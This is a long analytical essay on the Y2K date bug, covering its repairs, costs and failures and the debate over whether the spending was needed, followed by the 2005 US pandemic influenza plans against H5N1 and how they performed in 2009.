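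Storing years as two digits had once been a sensible way to save memory. Memory cost roughly a million times as much in 1960 as at the end of the century, according to The New York Review of Books. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1990s, had written programs with two-digit years decades earlier and reportedly told Congress that nobody expected them to last more than a few years.

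*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a software engineer who had led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the problem, describes several related faults. Some personal computers reset themselves to 1 April 1980 when they reached a year they could not handle. Some programs used the year 99 to mark the end of a file. Others did not treat 2000 as a leap year, because their programmers knew that century years are not leap years but forgot the exception for those divisible by 400. The lecture also covers embedded systems, chips built into lifts, factory controllers and other equipment, whose software was often undocumented.

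The most thorough repair was date expansion, which meant rewriting every stored year with four digits. It permanently removed the ambiguity about the century, but programmers had to change the programs, the files and every connected system together.

Windowing was cheaper. Programmers left the two digits in the data and added a rule for guessing the century. In Thomas's example, the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The dividing point, here 20, is called the pivot year. The program now correctly calculates the age of the person born in 1965 as 2000 − 1965 = 35. But it reads a birth year of 1915 as 2015 and calculates an age of −15. Organisations that exchange data also have to agree on a pivot. If a bank sets its pivot at 20 and an insurer sets one at 50, the bank's system reads a mortgage end date of "35" as 1935, while the insurer's reads it as 2035.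 Every fixed window also runs out eventually, and on 1 January 2020 the program in Thomas's example would read the year as 1920.

Each change was simple, but first someone had to find all the dates. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. When Thomas addressed the 60 heads of computing in a large British group, none was confident that they could rebuild the most important systems without introducing errors.

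### How the problem reached the top

Programmers had known about the fault for decades. Time reported that Bob Bemer, an early advocate of four-digit years, met with derision and retired in 1982. In 1977 Peter de Jager, a new computer operator at IBM, told his manager that a banking system would fail in 2000, and the manager laughed. *The Y2K Computer Bug* (Best, 1999) recounts that de Jager tried again in September 1993 with "Doomsday 2000", an article in *Computerworld*. A few organisations had already begun repairs, but most had not. The New York Stock Exchange finished its repairs by late 1996, after seven years and at a cost of $30 million. A British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995 found that 70% of computing managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers, and that only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

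Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, was the first prominent advocate in Washington for action on the problem. He learned of it in February 1996 and asked the Congressional Research Service to study it. His resulting letter to President Clinton, dated 31 July, appears in Moynihan (1996), *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*. Moynihan warned that a single large bank might have 500 million lines of code to check, at $1 a line, and that frightened customers might withdraw their money. He wanted a presidential aide to make sure that all federal agencies and the companies doing business with them were ready by 1 January 1999, a year ahead of the date change.

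Clinton did not take up the suggestion, as the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem later noted. Members of Congress kept pressing. In early 1997 Senators Robert Bennett and Alfonse D'Amato wrote to the six federal agencies that supervise banks and other lenders, and the replies worried them enough to hold a hearing in July, according to the committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. That month House members called for a Year 2000 "czar" because they thought the White House budget office was not watching the agencies closely enough, according to Route Fifty's *Hill calls for 2000 czar* (1997).

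Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, with John Koskinen as its chairman, and the Senate set up its special committee under Bennett in April. In July, Clinton told an audience that the problem was not "one of the summer movies where you can close your eyes". This was his first major speech on the subject, almost two years after Moynihan's letter.

Companies had more immediate reasons to act. Thomas recalled that by 1997 most auditors had written to their clients warning that they might not approve a business's accounts unless it could show that its essential systems would work in 2000. Visa prepared to fine banks whose card machines rejected cards expiring in "00". The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reminded companies that they had to tell investors about their Y2K problems. Directors also feared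 lawsuits, because a company that ignored such a widely publicised fault and then suffered a breakdown would have struggled to defend itself before a jury.

Companies were afraid that they would be sued if they shared what they knew about faulty products, so in October 1998 Congress limited their liability for Y2K information disclosed in good faith. Another law, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous suits. Apart from these laws, the federal effort was mostly coordination, publicity and repairs to the government's own computers, and companies did most of the work.

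No single event started the response to the Year 2000 problem. People mostly treated early failures as funny stories. A school in Minnesota invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join its infant class because the computer stored her birth year only as "88". A more serious warning came on 31 December 1996, when a control program at an aluminium plant could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. The plant shut down at once, which damaged equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about the failure in time to override the same program by hand.

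Tests probably did more to persuade managers than these accidents did. In mid-1997 Chrysler set the clocks at a car plant forward to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, so no one could enter or leave, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have worked out its employees' pay. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility ran a similar test, and the computers shut down the reactor. Astronomers cannot test a predicted asteroid impact in advance, but anyone with a computer could test it for the year 2000 in an afternoon. A manager who had seen a system fail such a test had little reason to suspect that the experts were exaggerating the danger to that system.

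But many of these tests came after the repair effort had begun, so they cannot have started it. The deadline explains the timing better. Bemer and de Jager had described the same fault when it was twenty years away, without result, and American spending peaked in 1998. The cause is clearer here than with the comet, since nobody would have paid for the repairs in those years without the date. But a known deadline also lets people wait until it is close. In *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2001), the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby pointed out that organisations could have corrected the fault during ordinary upgrades if they had started earlier.

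The one advantage of waiting was that repairs became cheaper. In 1996 consultants charged $1 to $2 to repair a line of code, and they expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, it fell to a few pennies because automated tools became so good at finding and fixing the dates.

### What it cost and what failed

Estimates of the cost vary widely. The table gives the main ones, most of which the Senate committee collected in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

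| Area | Estimated spending | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation, a market research firm |
| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |
| United States | $100 billion | Commerce Department, for 1995 to 2001 |
| United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation |
| United States | $150 to $225 billion | Gartner Group, a consultancy |
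| Australia | A$12 billion | Official estimate |

Nextgov's *Biggest Y2K costs behind U.S* (1999) reported that the Commerce Department's figure came to about $365 per American. The figure included about $8 billion of federal spending. There was no agreed method for estimating costs, and many organisations assumed a dollar per line of code. Thomas, who defends the spending, concedes that the worldwide totals rest on poor evidence. The totals also overstate the cost of the precaution, because some of the money bought new computers that companies would have needed within a few years anyway.

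Hundreds of things failed when the date came. In the United States, a fault delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and systems that warn of dangerous winds near runways went down at several airports until technicians restarted them. Bus ticket machines jammed in Australia. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, the charge for keeping *The General's Daughter* for a hundred years. A faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and only a trickle of data came through for days afterwards.

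The most serious harm went unnoticed for longer. In January 2000, a computer system used by nine British hospitals began miscalculating the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 women received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome, and some who were at high risk were told they needed no further tests. No one found the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition.

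The lists of failures are not very reliable. The Senate committee could not verify each incident or be certain that Y2K had caused it. Thomas cites reports of fifteen nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, while the committee lists minor glitches at seven American plants, all outside the safety systems. Organisations also had little reason to publicise their mistakes. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the international coordination centre, though reliable news services had reported many there. But nobody could have hidden a collapse of the power grid or the banks, and there was none.

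### Would it have been a disaster?

The Australian economist John Quiggin is the most thorough critic of the spending. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he accepts that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems and had some useful side effects, but argues that most of the money was wasted. He argues that, except in a few essential systems that had to run continuously, organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", correcting programs only after they went wrong, as they do with other bugs. He had already made this case in the Australian press in 1999, so his criticism was not just hindsight.

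Quiggin's best evidence comes from countries and organizations that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems. Most experts considered those repairs inadequate. Much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. The American and Australian governments advised their citizens against travelling to unprepared countries and planned to withdraw some embassy staff, but these countries were fine when the new year arrived. Schools and small businesses that had done nothing also had few problems when they reopened in January.

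Replying to the sceptics, an article in The Conversation argues that software companies distributed their corrections worldwide and so protected customers who had made no effort of their own. At a conference of Y2K managers in January 2000, Umpleby heard that multinational companies had repaired their own equipment in every country where they operated and then worked with their local suppliers. When Italy's coordinator finally began calling the main utilities, they told him the problem had already been fixed. Six to eight manufacturers made nearly all of the control systems that caused the most worry in power grids and pipelines, so their repairs could protect many customers.

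Late starters could also look up which equipment was faulty instead of testing everything. Some countries had fewer computers to repair, or could run their power stations by hand, as Russia and Ukraine did.

Quiggin finds the last point plausible for very poor countries but absurd for Italy, which had plenty of computers. If old mainframe programs were the main danger, less advanced countries should have suffered more. And if Italy could rely on other people's repairs, Australia could presumably have done the same.

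Italy's smooth January in 2000 is evidence that one country could start late while the Americans, the software companies and the multinationals did the early work. It doesn't show what would have happened if everybody had waited. Italy also did more than its reputation suggests. The International Data Corporation put Italy's 1999 spending at $2.5 billion, or about $97 per telephone line, about half the American figure of $195 for that year. The total gap was wider because the United States had spent far more in earlier years.

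Quiggin also argues that only the English-speaking countries responded on a large scale, and partly blames their laws, which make it easy to sue. But some analysts told the Senate committee that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States.

Small firms are a fairer test of fix on failure, since many of them did wait. The Senate committee's list includes malfunctions in the finance, personnel or production systems of more than 15% of small businesses in France. If that is roughly right, the faults were real and the firms coped. Koskinen's council suspected that small businesses had fixed their problems too quickly for anyone to report them, which Quiggin reads as an admission that the cheap strategy worked. It probably did for a shop or a school, but waiting is riskier for a bank that could find errors in millions of accounts or a government that could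 be unable to pay pensions.

Quiggin's other main argument is about what people knew before the deadline. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting programs were already handling the new dates. Gartner had predicted that about 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implied roughly twice as many in 2000. Quiggin saw no reports of critical systems failing in 1999, so the same ratio implied none in 2000. This should have reassured people about accounting software. But much of that software had already been repaired by 1999, so the lack of failures was partly a result of the work Quiggin was criticising. It was also weaker evidence about equipment that would not have to handle the new date until 1 January 2000.

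The tests provide the most direct evidence of what repairs prevented. Chrysler's security system shut down in 1997 because of the date fault, and without a repair it would presumably have done the same in 2000. The Ministry of Defence found that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired without repairs. But a failed test does not show how much harm would have followed. Someone at Chrysler would eventually have got the doors open, and a reactor that shuts itself down is working as designed.

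Some of the test figures support Quiggin's argument. Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* reported that a consultancy had tested 4,000 popular software packages and found that 64.2% could give faulty results, but that figure included programs that made only occasional mistakes. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% of them used dates, and 4% of those had a fault, or three or four controllers in the whole company. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts told the Senate committee to expect 2 to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the end of 1999 the estimate was 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. So most checks of individual devices found nothing. Quiggin sat on the board of a government organisation that had to consider whether its microwave ovens were compliant.

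The Down's syndrome tests are the best evidence against fix on failure, which works only if someone notices the failure. Unlike a locked door, a wrong age inside a medical calculation can look normal for months, and the hospitals' program had worked well for ten years. Thomas also stresses that Y2K differed from ordinary bugs because it could hit many unrelated systems at once. A company can usually call in a programmer when something breaks, but not if all its competitors need the same programmer at the same time.

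Both sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Quiggin wanted vigorous repairs to the most important systems. Thomas admits that consultants exaggerated the threat and that suppliers sometimes forced customers to replace equipment they knew had no clock in it. They disagree mainly about how much of the money went on essential repairs, which nobody knows. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor, told Slate in 2009 that 80 to 90% of the American money was well spent, but this was a guess, and he had worked on the preparations himself.

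The evidence supports repairing large systems that relied on dates, such as payrolls, benefits, bank accounts and medical records. The case for checking every device in every office is much weaker. Without the repairs, there would probably have been months of expensive disruption and some deaths or injuries from unnoticed errors. Civilisation probably would not have collapsed, although some people stockpiled food in case it did.

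### The preparedness paradox

The argument over whether the Year 2000 problem was serious or exaggerated is hard to settle because successful preparation removes the evidence that it was needed, which people call the preparedness paradox. A serious danger that people prepared for well can look the same afterward as an exaggerated one, whether or not people prepared for it.

| | The danger was serious | The danger was exaggerated |
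|---|---|---|
| People prepared | Little happens | Little happens |
| People did nothing | Disaster | Little happens |

Someone who sees only that people prepared and little happened cannot tell the two columns apart. In August 1999, for example, the clocks of the GPS satellites rolled over to zero without serious trouble. A reader commenting on Quiggin's later essay *Y2K* cited this as a case of engineers fixing a fault in time. Quiggin replied that the smooth rollover had supported the sceptics.

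People usually invoke the paradox to defend those who prepared well and got no thanks, but it protects wasteful preparation just as effectively. Quiggin noticed that anyone who recommended a full programme of repairs was safe, because they could credit the programme if nothing went wrong, while anyone who recommended waiting would save the organisation some money and take the blame for any breakdown. Each manager therefore had a rational reason to overspend, even if the combined spending made no sense.

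One way to find out more is to look at people who did not prepare, as Quiggin did, though they are a poor comparison if other people's work protected them. The other is to record the faults found before the deadline and estimate what each would have done. Companies' test results contained that information, but hardly anyone collected it. The Australian government's final account was 17 pages long and did not analyze costs and benefits, and the American council's was about 30 pages. Bennett's committee concluded that the effort had been justified, but it was partly judging its own work. Once the date had passed, people who had given the warnings were embarrassed, and those who had paid for the repairs did not want to learn that they had wasted their money.

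Because of this silence, Y2K has become a standard example of a false alarm, although the evidence that it was one is no better than the evidence that it was a narrow escape. Thomas and The Conversation both complain that people now cite it as a reason to ignore experts on other subjects, such as climate change.

### What remained, and the next deadlines

The organisations created for Y2K disappeared almost immediately after the rollover. Bennett's committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the international coordination centre was due to close the next day. Their work was tied to a fixed date, so they had nothing left to do once it passed, whereas Anthony Downs had expected agencies created during an alarm to outlive it.

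The lasting effects were mostly inside companies. Many had made their first full list of their computer systems, or had written down for the first time how their old programs worked. Computing managers gained influence, and more firms added a chief information officer to their senior management. American companies short of programmers had hired Indian firms such as Infosys and Wipro to help with the repairs, and kept sending them work afterwards. Emergency managers in all the American states had practised operating simultaneously. These benefits were real, but probably no one would have chosen to spend $100 billion to get them.

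Some of the repairs were temporary. In 2000 the Senate committee warned that windowed software might fail again as its pivot year approached, and that many organisations abroad had merely turned their clocks back. In 2017 Thomas said nobody knew how many such systems were still running. Any that used the window in Thomas's example would have failed at the start of 2020, and those that place two-digit years up to 50 in the twenty-first century will fail in 2051. These failures may look like ordinary bugs, and few people will connect them with a decision made in the 1990s.

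A separate fault is due in 2038. Many systems based on Unix, a widely used family of operating systems, count time in seconds from the start of 1970 and store the count as a signed 32-bit number. One bit holds the sign, so the count can go no higher than 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647 seconds, which is a little over 68 years. It will reach that limit at 03:14:07 Universal Time on 19 January 2038. A second later it will jump to a large negative number, which a program will read as a date in December 1901. Storing the count in 64 bits postpones the problem by about 290 billion years. Where that is impractical, programmers can give up the sign and use the extra bit to keep counting until 2106.

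Some of this work has begun. Some 25 years after Y2K, a programmer of embedded systems commented on Quiggin's essay that they were already converting devices to both of these formats. This job has a known deadline, unlike the replacement of encryption that quantum computers may one day break. The Senate committee expected little trouble in 2038 because Y2K had made programmers alert to dates. The Conversation expects most of the affected systems to be gone by then, though programmers in the 1960s also expected their systems to be gone before 2000.

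## H5N1 bird flu and the pandemic plans of 2005

On 1 November 2005 President George W. Bush announced a national strategy against pandemic influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion to carry it out. The request was a response to H5N1, a bird flu that had not been reported in any person or bird in the United States. Unlike the Year 2000 repairs, the work had no deadline, because no one could say when a pandemic would begin or whether H5N1 would cause it. Two months earlier, Hurricane Katrina had killed more than a thousand people on the Gulf Coast and shown how badly prepared the federal government was. It isn't obvious whether Katrina or H5N1 persuaded Congress, so this may not be a clear example of a government spending heavily on a danger before any harm.

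### Why H5N1 was alarming

Flu viruses carry their genes on eight separate segments of RNA. The genes mutate a little every year, so most adults keep partial immunity from earlier infections. Occasionally, though, two strains exchange segments and produce a virus to which hardly anyone is immune. If that virus also spreads easily, it causes a pandemic. *Pandemic Influenza* (Lister, 2005), a report to Congress, lists three in the twentieth century. The first, in 1918, killed at least 500,000 Americans, with the highest death rates among adults aged 20 to 50. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed about 70,000 and 34,000 Americans.

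The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, names three conditions for a flu pandemic: a new strain appears, it makes people ill, and it passes steadily from person to person. H5N1 met the first two in Hong Kong in 1997, where it infected 18 people and killed 6, according to Bush (2005) in *Remarks on the National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response*. This was the first documented case of a bird flu virus passing directly from birds to people. The authorities slaughtered the poultry and the outbreak ended, but the virus returned in 2003. By 1 November 2005 the WHO had counted another 122 cases and 62 deaths in Vietnam, Thailand, Cambodia and Indonesia. Nearly all the patients had caught it from birds, so the WHO kept its alert at phase 3 of 6, meaning that a new virus is infecting people but rarely or never spreads between them.

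H5N1 therefore fits the term "precursor" fairly closely, since only the third condition was missing. Unlike the comet that hit Jupiter, it also increased the danger, because every infected flock gave the virus more chances to infect people and adapt to them.

The figure that frightened people most, a death rate of about 50%, was probably too high, because doctors were more likely to notice and test severe cases than mild ones. Harris (2005), in *Fear of Flu Outbreak Rattles Washington*, also pointed out that a change allowing the virus to spread between people might make it far less lethal. The official forecasts did not depend on this figure. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) estimated that a pandemic could kill between 209,000 and 1.9 million Americans. The low estimate assumed a repeat of the 1957 or 1968 pandemic, and the high estimate assumed a repeat of 1918.

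### Before the hurricane

American health officials had been working on pandemic plans since the early 1990s with little support from above. In *Reflections on Preparedness*, Simonson, a former head of preparedness at HHS, writes that policymakers had ranked flu "just ahead of the common cold" as a threat for most of the previous fifty years. The department's pandemic plan was a working draft in 2001. The health secretary, Tommy Thompson, was due to be briefed on it on the morning of 11 September, but the attacks delayed the briefing by months. The anthrax letters that followed brought billions of dollars for defence against germ weapons. Some of the money went to flu research, but Simonson spent most of that period buying smallpox vaccine.

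The Nation's *Avian Flu*, a polemic from the summer of 2005, complained that the administration was spending far more on unlikely attacks than on the disease most likely to come. The budget history in the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) supports at least part of the complaint. In February 2003 the administration asked for $100 million to secure the supply of vaccine, and Congress granted half. The administration asked for $100 million again the next year. In October 2004, while Congress was considering the request, production failed at a factory that supplied half of the country's injectable seasonal flu vaccine, causing a nationwide shortage. Congress then granted the full amount. In May 2005 it added $58 million for vaccines and drugs, and $10 million to improve the sewers so that the only factory making injectable flu vaccine in the United States could expand.

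This early period fits DeLeo's account of avian influenza as an anticipatory problem, since attention in Congress rose with the small count of human cases. But the funding requests that followed were still fairly small. On 15 July 2005, six weeks before Katrina, the administration asked for another $150 million for antiviral drugs and trial H5N1 vaccines, on top of an earlier request for $120 million, for a total of $270 million for the 2006 financial year. In November it requested about $3.7 billion for the same year, nearly fourteen times as much.

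That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the hurricane, because officials were already working on something larger. Venkayya (2005) told reporters in a call on the day of the announcement, transcribed as *Press Briefing on the Avian Flu by Dr. Rajeev Venkayya*, that the budget process had begun in the spring and continued through the summer across seven departments. He was the White House official for biological defence and had reason to make the administration look far-sighted, but the plan itself supports his account. A *New York Times* report, reproduced by History News Network, describes a draft dated 30 September that ran to 381 pages, and HHS could hardly have written all of it in the month after Katrina. HHS had also published an earlier draft in August 2004, which some critics called vague.

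*The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, also influenced Bush, who read it in the summer of 2005 and gave it to Frances Townsend, the White House homeland security adviser. Townsend told this story fifteen years later in Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005*, which presents the book as the origin of the national plan. She was busy with terrorism and the hurricane season and did not welcome the planning assignment, but Bush told her the country needed a plan even if nothing happened while they were in office.

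Bush said in October 2005 that the book had heightened his concern, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Cites Flu Epidemic Risk, Suggests Role for Troops*. But his staff told TIME that he had started it in July, so it cannot have set off a budget process that was under way by the spring. It more likely explains why Bush took a personal interest in a subject that had been left to health officials, and his continued attention would have made it easier to coordinate seven departments.

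### What Katrina changed

Katrina struck on 29 August. In the last week of September, Michael Leavitt, Thompson's successor at HHS, briefed senators on bird flu in a closed session. He warned of 100,000 to 2 million American deaths. Officials had published these numbers many times, but some of those present told Harris that hearing them in private made them seem more urgent. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, said the briefing had "scared the hell out of me". The next day the Senate added $3.9 billion for flu preparations to a Pentagon spending bill.

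Tom Harkin, the Iowa Democrat who pushed for the money, argued in the Congressional Record (2005) that the government had been unprepared for 11 September and Katrina despite clear warnings, and that avian flu would be next. Bill Frist, the Republican leader and a doctor, had been giving speeches on pandemics since December 2004. He told Harris that the poor response to Katrina was one reason people were now listening. Irwin Redlener, who ran a disaster preparedness centre at Columbia University, called the sudden interest a "post-Katrina effect". Michael Enzi, a Wyoming Republican, objected in the Congressional Record that agencies were already working on the flu and that a defence bill was the wrong place for the money.

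Katrina also tested the country's response to a medical emergency. Elin Gursky, a public health expert quoted in Government Executive's *Medical Catastrophe* (2005), pointed out that finding hospital beds, sorting casualties and coping with mass deaths are much the same work in a flood and a pandemic. She thought the country was no readier for a pandemic than it had been for Katrina.

Two other developments often listed as causes came too late to explain the Senate's first vote on 29 September. H5N1 reached Europe in October, when Romania and Turkey found it in birds. Before the vote, Harkin could cite only its spread to Kazakhstan and Russia. In early October, scientists also published the complete genome of the 1918 virus and announced that they had rebuilt it. Earlier experiments had shown that some of its genes made the immune systems of mice overreact and damage their lungs, and H5N1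 seemed to have a similar effect in people. This gave officials a biological reason to compare H5N1 with the worst pandemic on record instead of milder ones. Both developments may have influenced the decisions that followed. The Senate approved nearly $8 billion on 27 October, as California Healthline's *Senate Approves $8B To Fund Avian Flu Preparedness Efforts* reported, and Bush made his own request five days later.

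Kingdon used the word "spillover" for a window on one subject that helps to open a window on another. Katrina is a good example. TIME observed that bird flu suited Bush politically because it let him look decisive when he was under attack over the hurricane. House and Senate negotiators took the flu money out of the health spending bill, and the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee expected it to go into a bill for Katrina recovery, according to California Healthline's *Lawmakers Reject Funding for Avian Flu in Labor-HHS-Education Measure*. In December Congress put it in the Pentagon bill, along with $29 billion for the damaged regions.

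Katrina had little influence on the plan's contents, however. Vaccine factories and antiviral drugs do not help in a flood. They address weaknesses that H5N1 and the vaccine shortage of 2004 had revealed.

### Countries without a hurricane

Other governments prepared for the same bird flu without having had a disaster like Katrina. Britain published a pandemic plan in March 2005 and ordered 14.6 million courses of the antiviral drug Tamiflu, enough for about a quarter of its people. In June, Frist complained in a lecture at Harvard that the United States would have to queue behind Britain, France and Canada. In a Senate speech that autumn, reproduced by Vote Smart, the Illinois Democrat Richard Durbin said that Japan had had a plan since 1997.

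Britain's order is the best evidence that the threat of H5N1 alone could change policy. Britain had set a target of having drugs for a quarter of its population, without a disaster at home, eight months before the American strategy of November 2005 set the same target. The United States would probably have adopted a similar plan eventually even without Hurricane Katrina, but the hurricane explains why Congress paid for it so quickly, and perhaps why it paid so much.

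The WHO also acted before the hurricane. Early in 2005 it replaced its 1999 pandemic plan with one that set out what the WHO and each government should do in each of the six phases. In the plan's annex, the WHO preferred voluntary measures to compulsory ones and did not necessarily recommend methods that countries had used against SARS, such as taking passengers' temperatures at airports, because flu spreads more easily. In May its member states adopted new International Health Regulations, which require them to report outbreaks of international concern. SARS was a more important cause of these rules than H5N1.

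Laboratories abroad depended on countries with outbreaks for virus samples, which they used to track changes in the virus and prepare vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths than any other country, announced that it had stopped sending samples. It objected that companies in rich countries would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with a framework under which manufacturers contribute money or products in return for access to samples.

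### The money

Most of Bush's request was for vaccines and drugs. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2005) divides the request into the following items, which add up to slightly less than the total.

| Purpose | Amount requested |
|---|---|
| Faster vaccine production in cell cultures | $2.8 billion |
| Buying vaccine | $1.519 billion |
| Stockpiling antiviral drugs | $1.029 billion |
| Developing new treatments and vaccines | $800 million |
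| Preparing federal, state and local government | $644 million |
| Detecting and containing outbreaks abroad | $251 million |

The largest item was meant to replace the 1950s method of growing flu virus in chicken eggs with growing it in cells in steel tanks. Manufacturers using eggs needed more hens before they could quickly make more vaccine, and the H5N1 vaccine required a much larger dose than the seasonal one. With cells, a factory can switch its tanks over from other vaccines when a pandemic begins. Bush wanted enough capacity to make vaccine for every American within six months.

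The first pandemic funding law, which Bush signed on 30 December 2005, provided $3.8 billion and protected vaccine makers from lawsuits over products used in a declared health emergency. Congress gave HHS slightly more for 2006 than the administration had requested. Nextgov's *Congress cuts $3.46B from Bush's avian flu request* (2005) made the result sound like a defeat for the president, although the $3.46 billion was exactly what the administration had requested for HHS for 2007 and 2008. A second law in June 2006 added $2.3 billion, bringing the total to $6.1 billion. CIDRAP News' *Congress approves $2.3 billion for pandemic readiness* (2006) noted that negotiators had dropped a $289 million fund to compensate people injured by a pandemic vaccine.

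The last instalment, about $1.2 billion for 2008, never came as an emergency grant. In 2007 Congress tried twice to provide $625 million. Bush vetoed the first bill, which was mainly about the Iraq war, and negotiators removed the flu money from the second. In November he vetoed a health spending bill that contained another $764 million. The Congressional Research Service's figures for HHS show how brief the surge was:

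| Financial year | HHS appropriations for pandemic flu |
|---|---|
| 2004 | $50 million |
| 2005 | $182 million |
| 2006 | $5,683 million |
| 2007 | $100 million |

The drop in funding in 2007 was less severe than it looks, because HHS could spend much of the 2006 money later. But a stockpile expires and a surveillance network needs staff every year, and Congress had paid for both mainly from an account meant for one-off or short-term needs.

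### What the plans produced

In May 2006 the White House followed the strategy with a plan that gave federal agencies more than 300 tasks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress to ask President for update on National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza*. Leavitt reported in *Pandemic Planning Update VI*, as he left office, that HHS had invested more than $5.6 billion by the end of 2008. It had bought 12.2 million courses of H5N1 vaccine, against a goal of 20 million, and more than 150 million masks and respirators. It also had contracts worth over $1 billion with manufacturers developing vaccines grown in cells, and expected to have the capacity it wanted by 2011.

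The drug stockpile was closest to completion. The federal government had bought all 50 million of its planned courses, 44 million to treat patients and six million for two attempts to contain an early outbreak by distributing drugs widely in the area. The states were supposed to buy another 31 million, with the federal government paying a quarter of the price, and had bought 23 million. As a result, some Americans had a smaller reserve than others because of where they lived, an issue a reporter had raised with Venkayya on the first day.

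HHS also spent over $350 million abroad and trained rapid-response teams from 112 countries. Bush had originally asked for $100 million to help the states finish and practise their plans, but Congress gave state and local governments $600 million. Even so, Leavitt warned that not every state had an adequate plan for getting pills to patients quickly. Michael Osterholm, a prominent campaigner for preparedness, had already worried in CIDRAP News' *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic* (2005) that too many people were relying on drugs that work only if patients take them within two days of falling ill.

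Perhaps the most influential product of this planning, guidance on community mitigation, cost very little. A vaccine for a new strain would take months, so White House advisers and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, looked for ways to slow a pandemic in the meantime. Researchers compared American cities in 1918 and found that those which closed schools, churches and theatres early, and combined several such measures, had much lower peaks in deaths. The CDC used these findings in its February 2007 guidance, which graded pandemics from 1 to 5 by the share of patients who died. For the worst two categories, it recommended keeping the sick and their households at home, cancelling large gatherings and closing schools for up to twelve weeks.

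In December 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. It created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary market. Unlike the emergency money, BARDA was a permanent part of the Department of Health and Human Services.

### Was it a scare?

Sceptics objected immediately. *Avian Influenza Facts and Fiction* (2005) criticised the "whopping" $5 billion for vaccines and drugs because H5N1 had been infecting poultry workers for years without starting a pandemic. A later AIER essay, *A Retrospective on the Avian Flu Scare of 2005*, calls the proposed measures draconian. Bush had suggested using the military to enforce quarantines, which would have alarmed even people who accepted the forecasts.

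The critics had a good precedent in the swine flu campaign of 1976. Early that year a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine flu virus that seemed related to the 1918 virus. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people received the injection. The virus never spread. Lister reports that investigators linked the vaccine to a rare neurological condition in more than 500 people, 32 of whom died. The affair damaged confidence in public health officials. The situation in 2005 was uncomfortably similar, with a handful of cases, a comparison with 1918 and an expensive programme under a worried president.

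The important difference from 1976 is that officials in 2005 decided separately whether to make a vaccine and whether to inject it. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated the 1976 affair for the health department, had criticised officials for treating these as one decision. In 2005 most of the H5N1 vaccine went into storage, which risked wasting money but not harming anyone.

The case for the spending also doesn't depend on H5N1. Three pandemics in a century imply a yearly chance of about 3%. According to a later Congressional Budget Office (CBO) document, the office estimated that a mild pandemic would reduce American output by about 1% and a severe one by about 4.25%. In 2005, 1% was roughly $130 billion. The expected loss over ten years from mild pandemics alone was therefore nearly $40 billion, and a $7.1 billion programme would pay for itself if it prevented about a fifth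 of that. Counting the lives saved would strengthen the case. The calculation is crude, though, and one study that the CBO cited gives smaller losses for a repeat of the 1918 pandemic.

This argument would have been just as good in 1995, when no politician was interested in it. The warnings about H5N1 predicted the next pandemic poorly, but they gave people a reason to prepare for one. The critics are right that no H5N1 pandemic came. Supporters cannot invoke the preparedness paradox and say the plans prevented one, because stockpiled drugs do not stop a virus in Asian poultry from changing. Slaughtering infected flocks may have helped, but luck or biology probably did more. A fairer test of the plans is how they performed in the pandemics that did come.

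### The pandemics of 2009 and 2020

The next pandemic came in April 2009, from pigs in Mexico rather than birds in Asia. It was an H1N1 virus to which many older people had some immunity. The CDC later estimated that it killed about 12,500 Americans, fewer than many seasonal flu epidemics, though a larger share of the dead were young.

Some of the preparation was useful immediately. Within days the federal government began sending the states 11 million courses of antiviral drugs, along with masks and respirators. The CDC at first advised schools with cases to close for up to two weeks, but withdrew the advice in early May when the illness proved mild. Congress still had to provide another $7.65 billion, more than Bush's entire 2005 request (CIDRAP News, *Congress approves $7.65 billion for pandemic flu response*).

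The vaccine was disappointing because most doses arrived after the autumn wave had peaked, though the first came in October. The new factories were not ready, so manufacturers still grew nearly all of the vaccine in eggs, where the virus multiplied slowly. If the virus had been as deadly as that of 1918, the central promise of the strategy would have failed. In 2010, Simonson called H1N1 "at most, a dress rehearsal" and warned that neither the existing drugs nor a new vaccine made for each strain could contain a severe pandemic. He also feared that the country would declare victory and move on.

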